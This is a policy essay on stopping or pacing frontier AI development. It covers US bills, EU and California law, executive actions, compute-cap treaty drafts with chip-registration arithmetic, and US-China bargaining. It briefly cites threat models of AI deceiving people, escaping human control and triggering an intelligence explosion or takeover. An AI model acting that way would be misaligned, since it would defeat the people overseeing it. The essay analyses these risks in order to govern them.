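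The definition of superintelligence is the bill's weakest point. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, it covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or can easily be modified to do so. That is a much lower bar than outperforming people at essentially everything. Amodei already describes AI as surpassing human capabilities in one domain after another, and a prosecutor could cite his statements as evidence that a system meets the definition.

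The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Even so, American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids, so the sponsors would do well to redraft this part.

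The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Developers that deployed without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would not require models to do well in the tests before release. It would also require the department to draw up options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation, which would take effect only if Congress enacted them.

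Other bills work differently:

- The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safeguards. Sanders introduced it on 25 March 2026 and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would restrain the growth of computing capacity, which a pause on training leaves untouched.
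- The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).
- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents, as Common Dreams reports.

Congress had enacted none of these by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the Sanders-Casar bill unlikely to pass under the Republican majority. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but it is unclear whether their moderates support the bill, and President Trump could veto it unless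 two-thirds of each chamber voted to override him. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the new Congress as an opportunity for light regulation. A testing requirement seems more likely to survive than a ban.

### What Europe and California can stop

The EU AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The developer can appeal to the EU's courts. But the act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training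 run.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires only risk management and disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no official can refuse permission for a model. If a developer's framework commits it to stop at some capability, California can penalise it for carrying on. But the developer can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

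### What the president has done without Congress

In early June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

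The episode shows that the US government can take a frontier model off the market within days, but this way of restraining AI has obvious defects. No statute specified which test Anthropic had to pass, and in November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Amodei has understandably asked for a defined administrative process to replace what he calls arbitrary and secretive decisions. Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model for its own use, because they govern the transfer of technology to foreigners.

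The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and company leaders signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments. The name refers to AI in general, and Roll Call reports that Trump prefers "superintelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

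So the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Karpf warned about this kind of arrangement in September. He argued that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, while a monitor without that backing ends up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. An audit may still uncover problems that a company wants to fix, but a voluntary accord can't make the company stop training.

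### How long would each limit last?

| Instrument | Next president | Courts | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Can abandon it | Have little to enforce | Matters little, since companies hire the auditors |
| June executive order | Can revoke it in a day | Can block action that exceeds the president's powers | Testing stops without staff |
| Export controls on a model | Can lift them | Have only limited review | Matters little |
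| Federal statute | Cannot repeal it, but may not enforce it | Can strike it down or read it narrowly | Congress can cut off the money |
| State law | Cannot repeal it, but can sue the state | Can find that federal law overrides it | The state pays |

A statute is the most durable of these, but it still depends on a president willing to enforce it. In 2024 Congress banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law and extended that order repeatedly while he sought a sale. An AI limit would be more durable if state attorneys general or private plaintiffs could also enforce it, though this would lead to more lawsuits and less consistent rulings.

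Limits that rest on old or vague laws are especially vulnerable in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of vast economic importance, and stopping frontier AI would surely raise such a question. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A judge, rather than the agency's scientists, could therefore decide what "significantly greater capabilities" means. Export controls are better protected, because Congress has exempted them from most of the usual judicial review of agency decisions.

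The effect of a funding ban depends on what happens when the agency does nothing. In 1992 Congress barred the federal firearms agency from spending money on applications by convicted people to regain their gun rights, and it renewed the bar year after year. The law still allowed the applications, but nobody processed them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Bean* (2002) that the applicants could not go to court instead, because the agency had not actually refused them.

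If AI developers needed a licence before training, a similar cut to the agency's funding could freeze the whole industry. Under OpenAI's plan, it would remove the safeguard, because developers may proceed if the agency misses its deadline. Someone who wants a lasting limit should therefore favour a rule that forbids training until the agency approves it. Such a rule would also give the industry's lobbyists a reason to ask Congress to fund the agency properly.

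### Should federal law override the states?

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this preemption. The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", which would rule out a state training limit.

Supporters of preemption argue that the worst risks cross state borders and that developers need one set of rules. A limit in one state is also easy to escape, since a company can train its next model in another. OpenAI proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress copies the common elements of the laws in California, New York and Illinois and then preempts the states. Khan warns that preemption takes effect at once, while the government still has to develop ways to measure loss of control or recursive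 self-improvement. For several years there might be no working state or federal law.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its June framework, accepts preemption of state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and only for the safety functions that the law covers. By November Amodei wanted any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with him, and they also agree that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from liability for the harm it causes. Mowshowitz would allow preemption on ordinary matters such as content labels, but almost none for frontier models.

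Trump has tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to use federal funding to pressure states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws. An executive order alone cannot, but agency regulations can override state law where Congress has given the agency that authority. Khan's advice to Congress, which amounts to leaving state laws in place until the federal system can serve the same purpose, would be hard to improve on.

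### Would one country's limit hand the lead to another?

This is the main political objection to all of these laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium in two television interviews on 13 September, warned about China, and said that safety was the companies' responsibility (Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*). Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

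A national law that requires a licence before release can cover any model sold in the country, including those that foreign developers trained abroad. But it cannot stop a Chinese company from training a model in China, or from using that model to build a better one.

This objection is much stronger against the Sanders-Casar pause than against Amodei's speed limit. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, and argues that the United States has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. If a 90-day wait delays American developers by 45 days per generation, as in the earlier example, and Chinese developers keep their own pace, a six-month lead lasts four generations. It lasts longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on American advances. An open-ended halt like the Sanders-Casar pause would continue after the lead ran out.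 Even under the speed limit, though, the disadvantage to the United States grows every year.

Congress could write the law to suspend the limit once a foreign developer reaches a stated capability. American companies would then have a strong incentive to exaggerate what their foreign rivals could do, so intelligence agencies would have to check the companies' claims.

Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would have the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

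## What would an international agreement forbid?

The most detailed proposal is a fifteen-article draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI. Articles I, II, IV, V, VI and VIII contain the limits. The other nine cover how the parties would run, check, enforce, amend and leave the agreement.

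### A ban that rests on numbers

Article I forbids governments from developing superintelligence or allowing anyone on their territory to do so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether a system meets this definition, because conclusive proof would require the destruction itself. The draft therefore includes a presumption that any unauthorised AI development exceeding the agreement's numerical limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that secretly trained a translation model above those limits would be treated as if it had been trying to build superintelligence.

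The limits on training are as follows:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

A training cap of 10^24 FLOP is very low. Ten thousand chips running at full speed for 100 days would perform 86 times that much computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times the cap to train its V3 model, and developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and because better methods will make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable by the time any treaty takes effect. Governments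 have accepted limits below their existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

The draft does not require anyone to scrap existing models. Developers have published many of them for anyone to download, and the drafters see no feasible way to stop people from running the copies. The draft instead restricts further training, with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Without that limit, a developer could take a model already far above the cap and train it with almost another 10^24 FLOP. The limit is defined per run, so inspectors would have to watch for companies that split a large update into many small ones.

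In the monitored band, a developer has to hand over its training code and an estimate of the compute, and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing before training starts. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and officials can ask for copies of the partly trained model or order a pause. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version that accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was less strict and normally treated 30 days without a response from the treaty's agency as approval. Under the current text, a Chinese inspector could stop a medium-sized project at an American university. Requiring both approvals gives each government strong assurance about the other, but it is also one of the hardest terms for either to accept.

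The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work it considers safe. These exceptions could allow training runs above the cap.

### How many chips should an owner have to register?

Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft also has to define which hardware it covers. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely.

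Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, a well-funded university lab might own a cluster of that size.

The limit of sixteen follows from the training cap. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, but in a real training run it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it achieves 40% of its top speed, sixteen chips perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second. There are about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so the cluster performs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year and needs five years to reach 10^24. The same calculation gives these times for other clusters:

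| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

A registration threshold should be low enough that nobody could finish a prohibited run on unregistered chips in a useful amount of time. A threshold of 1,000 chips would fail because a violator could finish within a month. At 100 chips, the run would take most of a year, which a patient government might accept. At 16 chips, it would take so long that the violator would probably fall behind or get caught.

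The two limits depend on each other. If the treaty allowed training up to 10^25 FLOP, governments could raise the registration threshold to 160 chips and still have the same five years. A stricter training cap means inspectors have to look for smaller clusters, which are harder to find.

A violator could also need less than five years. Scher and colleagues assume that the violator uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and achieves 50% of the chip's top speed. Sixteen H100s would then reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. They call this "somewhat impractical", which seems fair for a private group, but a determined state could probably wait that long.

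The threshold does much less to protect the limit on further training. Under the drafters' assumptions, someone with a downloaded model and sixteen unregistered chips, worth half a million dollars, could exceed the limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks. Lowering the threshold to eight chips, which the drafters say may become necessary, would extend this to about five months. To extend it to two years, governments would have to register anyone who owned two H100s.

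A violator could also combine several small clusters. Twenty clusters with 320 chips in total, running at 40% of top speed, would take three months to complete a 10^24 FLOP training run. The draft forbids combining clusters in this way, and for now slow connections between distant sites make it inefficient. A better method of training over ordinary internet connections would make the registration threshold much less useful, whatever its level.

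### What a compute limit misses

A FLOP limit weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP two years from now would match one that needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. To keep the permitted capability constant, the coalition would have to lower the cap from 10^24 to about 10^23 FLOP after two years. After a little over four years, the cap would have to be 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft leaves training unrestricted.

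The registration threshold would have to fall at the same rate, from sixteen chips to about five after one year and about two after two years. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

Training limits also don't cover the compute a developer uses after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on each one for longer, or if many copies work together. Neither method changes the model's weights, so neither counts as training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling this use of compute would require more invasive measures. They therefore want to halt development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous merely to run.

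In August 2025, the drafters thought that existing models were not obviously able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That may no longer be true, since by May 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. The draft would let such a model keep running but make it illegal to use it for prohibited research. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the model was working on, as well as whether anyone was training it.

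### Banning research

Article VIII is meant to stop better methods from undermining the other limits. It restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods of training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

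Officials would classify each project as either banned or controlled, and controlled projects could continue under monitoring. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing. Governments would check compliance through interviews with researchers and other means. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

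Training methods developed for one application can often be used in others. Suppose a meteorologist finds a faster way to adjust a weather model's parameters during training. The same method might make a general-purpose model much cheaper to train. The article covers methods that "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute required, and the meteorologist can't easily predict whether an official will think these words apply. Cautious scientists would probably avoid much work that the treaty wasn't meant to stop.

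The ban could also obstruct the safety research that the halt is supposed to allow time for, because some of that research makes models more capable. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but it would need a much clearer rule for research that changes how models learn.

In the United States, a ban on publishing would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. But they admit that the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Nuclear weapons design is also a much narrower subject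 than machine learning, which universities teach worldwide.

A better precedent may be the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to guidelines that prohibited some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. They wrote the rules themselves and could describe the forbidden experiments fairly precisely. AI researchers would first have to agree on which experiments are too dangerous.

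The drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they argue that without this restriction, ordinary computers would eventually be enough to build something dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those computers or give up. The arithmetic supports them if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, as it has historically. A home computer with a fifth of an H100's speed performs about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP a year at 40% use, one four-hundredth of the 10^24 cap. After about five and a half more years of that trend, it could do the equivalent of today's 10^24 FLOP run in one year, assuming it had enough memory.

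But the trend might not continue under a cap. Researchers have improved their methods while their computing budgets grew enormously, and they usually need large experiments to learn whether a method works at scale. Limiting compute alone would probably slow the search for better methods, although nobody knows by how much. If the effect is large, a treaty could restrict far less research than this draft does.

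Scher and colleagues also concede that a government could abuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers. They think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. This risk is a good reason not to race towards superintelligence, but it doesn't show that an agreement needs a research ban.

### A cap on models already in use

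*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that uses the same figure of 10^24 FLOP but forbids much more above it. Governments would have to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of any system over the cap, for civilian or military purposes. Few models exceeded the cap in 2023. Applied literally today, the treaty would outlaw the main commercial chatbots and every downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120B, a model published by OpenAI that took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

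A ban on possession would cover existing models that can do AI research, which the MIRI draft leaves running. But governments would have to withdraw products people use every day and track down copies on private computers. A treaty could more easily forbid possession of future models above the cap, since few copies would exist.

Miotti would also regulate models trained with between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP. Their developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as secure storage, outside audits and predictions of dangerous capabilities. A university lab with sixteen H100s can pass 10^21 FLOP in under two days, so this rule would affect many more people than the MIRI draft's monitored band.

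A treaty's compute limits also depend on how it counts operations. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that hardly any of its operations count. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting operations both as performed and as 16-bit equivalents, then using the higher total.

Miotti's treaty also bans artificial general intelligence, regardless of how much compute was used to develop it. The treaty defines this as AI that performs at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". The ban would cover a very efficient model that falls below the compute cap. But the definition, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, might also cover models already on sale.

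### Audits with a power to pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed earlier proposals and found that their lowest training-compute thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some proposals reserve the largest models for a joint international laboratory. Under Tolga Bilge's, only such a laboratory could exceed 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A treaty could instead let developers train models of any size until an auditor finds a serious danger.

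Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international laboratory. They don't propose a specific compute threshold. National AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would choose one and revise it. The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and risk management. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the developer's government would have to ensure that development paused.

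Tests measure danger more directly than a count of operations, but they can detect an ability only after the model has acquired it. By then, someone may have stolen a copy of the model. Testing at intervals shortens the delay. Scher and colleagues would still object that a conservative cap on operations is the only safe choice when nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous ability.

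Test results can also mislead. A small change in a question's wording can alter a model's score considerably, and testers cannot think of every way a model might do harm. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations can't certify that a system is safe.

Tests can also exaggerate danger. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model can answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A model that can't answer them is probably safe in that respect. Righetti suggests harder tests that would convince policymakers, such as a trial in which some novices get help from the model and others don't. Such a trial would take much longer than a set of questions, and the developer would want to keep training in the meantime.

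The proposal isn't clear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, which is likely to be common. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but governments have to impose a pause only if the institutes determine that it does. The treaty would be much stronger if training had to stop until the institutes approved the model, although a slow or hostile institute could then block a harmless one.

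Besides tests, Scholefield and colleagues propose security and management audits, which other high-risk industries already use and which could begin before the science of testing matures. The institutes could also require a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a stated level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims for less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core suffers damage. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable data on the chance that a new AI model escapes human control.

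The Existential Risk Observatory, which published the proposal, says mass unemployment and extreme inequality are outside its scope. A halt would at least delay both, which the MIRI drafters count as an advantage of their plan.

### Pacing without a halt

A milder agreement would let training continue but limit how much compute companies use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute, that an independent auditor verify the figures, and that no more than 15% of it go to capabilities research. In the paper's example, a company that starts at 64% would shift chips to serving customers, running safeguards and doing safety research. The AI Futures Project, which published the plan, says its earlier ideas for pacing within the United States could also work internationally.

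Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement, by about a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it quadruples in a year, and 15% of it then equals 60% of the original total. That is almost as much as the company used for capabilities research before the cap. To hold the compute used for this research steady, governments would have to halve the permitted share every six months or limit the number of chips.

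Like Amodei's speed limit, the plan depends on someone separating capabilities research from safety research. Even serving customers can help train the next model if the company learns from their conversations. The example disclosure counts customer use that the company learns from in this way towards the limit.

Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay would most likely not prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the time to put a more durable policy in place, perhaps MIRI's.

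### What would people still be allowed to do?

| Activity | MIRI draft | Miotti's cap | Audit and pause | 15% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a current chatbot | Legal on chips that inspectors can check | Illegal if the model took more than 10^24 FLOP | Legal | Legal |
| Running a large downloaded model at home | Legal | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP | Legal | Legal |
| Training a small medical model below 10^21 FLOP | Legal | Legal | Legal below the audit threshold | Legal |
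| Training a new frontier model | Illegal | Illegal | Legal unless auditors find an unacceptable risk | Legal within the company's 15% |
| Publishing a far cheaper way to train general-purpose AI | Probably illegal | Legal | Legal | Legal |

The MIRI draft would protect chatbots less than the table suggests. If officials could not confirm that a data centre was running old models and not training new ones, its owner would have to switch off the AI chips. The two leading governments could also limit how many new chips manufacturers make each year. A legal service might therefore become slower or more expensive.

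Chatbots would also stop improving much. A company could still correct faults and add recent information, but a training run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and no single run could exceed 10^23 FLOP. For a model that took 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the largest permitted update would use about 1/860 of the original compute. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would forgo useful AI, but think the lower risk of extinction justifies the loss.

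## Why would the United States, China and other states join?

A treaty that sets the same limits for everyone can still leave its members unequal. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so the country with the best models when it took effect would keep that advantage. In late 2026 the United States had the best models. American negotiators would worry about giving up a lead they might need, and Chinese negotiators about being stuck in second place.

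### Bargaining over the lead

Suppose the United States is six months ahead and the two countries normally advance at the same speed. They could consider several kinds of restraint:

| Restraint | What happens to the American lead | Who has more reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop today | It lasts as long as the deal does | China |
| Both stop at today's American level | It disappears in six months, when China gets there | United States |
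| Both continue at half speed | China needs twelve months, not six, to reach today's American level | China, if it hoped to overtake |
| Only the United States slows to half speed | It disappears after twelve months | United States |

Two governments that both want a halt may still disagree about where to stop. Stopping at the same capability level is fairer to China, but the United States would have to stop first and trust China to stop when it caught up six months later. If inspectors couldn't measure capability well, China might pass the agreed level without anyone noticing. In return, the United States could reasonably ask for safeguards such as inspectors in Chinese data centres from the first day.

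Governments that feared losing control of superintelligence would care less about having the lead in AI, but Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests that he doesn't see it this way.

### Slowing down by the length of the lead

In his September essay, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more than that, he warns, those projects could pull ahead and be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

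Democracies' lead over China limits how long they can slow down alone. Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. To gain that much time, democracies would have to lengthen their lead, perhaps by restricting China's access to chips, or persuade China to slow down too.

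Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, an essay on Amodei's proposal, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead consists of. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has more AI at work in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. Drones also require minerals, energy and manufacturing. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by enabling a cyberattack that the victim can't detect or repair. This is a serious problem for Amodei's rule, because without an agreed measure of the lead, nobody can say when the budget has run out, and a company that no longer wanted to slow down could always claim that it had.

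Bauschard also objects that a large American lead may be dangerous in itself. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI, acting before their advantage became durable. Amodei's plan offers China little in this situation, since the United States would slow down only while it stayed ahead.

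### Trading throttling for pacing

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China needs a stronger reason to agree, because it will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle China, and use that threat to get a deal that restrains both sides. The obvious way to do this is to restrict China's supply of AI chips, because American companies design most of the best ones.

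As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose China values racing freely at 5, a mutual deal at 3, and racing while throttled by the United States at 2. If China thinks the United States will carry out its threat with probability p, refusing the deal is worth 5(1 − p) + 2p, or 5 − 3p. China does better to sign only if p is more than two-thirds.

China also has to believe the United States when it promises to stop throttling. Suppose China is 90% sure that it will be throttled if it refuses to sign, which makes refusing worth 2.3. Signing is worth 3 if the United States keeps its promise and 1 if it throttles China anyway. If q is the chance that the United States breaks its promise, signing is worth 3 − 2q on average, and China should refuse if q is more than 35%.

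Finally, throttling must lower the value of racing enough that China prefers the deal. If it lowered that value only from 5 to 4, China would refuse the deal even if it were certain that the United States would carry out the threat.

The American record on carrying out such threats is mixed. During 2025 the two countries escalated their restrictions on each other and then negotiated them down. By the end of the year, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026), the Trump administration was refraining from new export controls for fear of upsetting the truce. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue, and approved sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 in December. Chinese officials could conclude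 that the United States will lift controls in exchange for economic concessions. That would make a bargain easier, but they might expect to offer money or soybean purchases instead of restraint in AI development.

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department changed the policy again, tightening restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, but considers a middle path more likely than either. A middle path would be a problem for Goldstein and Salib's proposal, which needs firm enforcement if China refuses and full relief if it agrees.

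It is also unclear how much throttling would hurt China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for the H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own chip industry, and that it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If he is right about the gap, losing access to foreign chips would hurt considerably. But the lack of orders suggests that Beijing is already willing to accept much of that harm to become independent. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) similarly said that China didn't want the earlier sales.

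China can retaliate as well. In October 2025 it agreed to pause new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, while the United States suspended a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Restricting trade more widely would also hurt Americans. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the cost of a sharp break with the Chinese economy at more than $1 trillion in lost American sales over a decade, and warns that separating the semiconductor industries alone would harm partners such as Taiwan.

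### Do export controls make a deal less likely?

One argument against US controls on chip exports is that a deal requires trust as well as leverage. The United States did not impose the controls to obtain a mutual pause. The Biden administration wanted to keep advanced technology from China's military, and Trump wants to win the race. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it signs, it has no reason to sign. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, and every chip it learns to make reduces what the United States can later offer or withhold.

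Defenders of chip restrictions usually reply that a country with free access to the best chips would have less reason to bargain. This argument has some merit. The new restrictions also did not stop Xi from meeting Trump three days later. But what the two leaders agreed there would require little sacrifice from either, so the meeting is weak evidence that China would accept a limit on its best developers while under pressure.

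Chinese officials speak publicly of cooperation. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But shared standards would not necessarily slow China's AI development, and at least some people in Beijing are wary of the arms control precedents that Western proposals rely on. A columnist who met Communist Party advisers, laboratory directors and national security experts there mentioned to one person that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" (QOSHE's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026)). American negotiators are likely to hear this argument,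 even though it poorly explains the Soviet collapse.

A threat would probably work better if the United States stated in advance which export controls it would lift, and when. It could, for example, license a fixed number of chips for each Chinese data centre that admitted inspectors. China would get something at each step, and the United States could stop issuing licences if the inspections stopped. This would require American politicians to treat the controls as temporary, which few of them do.

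### Three routes to an agreement

The United States and China could agree on terms first and then ask other countries to join, which is the route MIRI prefers. This brings in the two governments whose consent matters most, and two parties can make trades that a conference of nearly 200 could not. But the other countries would have had no part in writing the treaty, and they might see it as a way for the two powers to keep everyone else out. Non-nuclear states have made the same complaint about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for decades.

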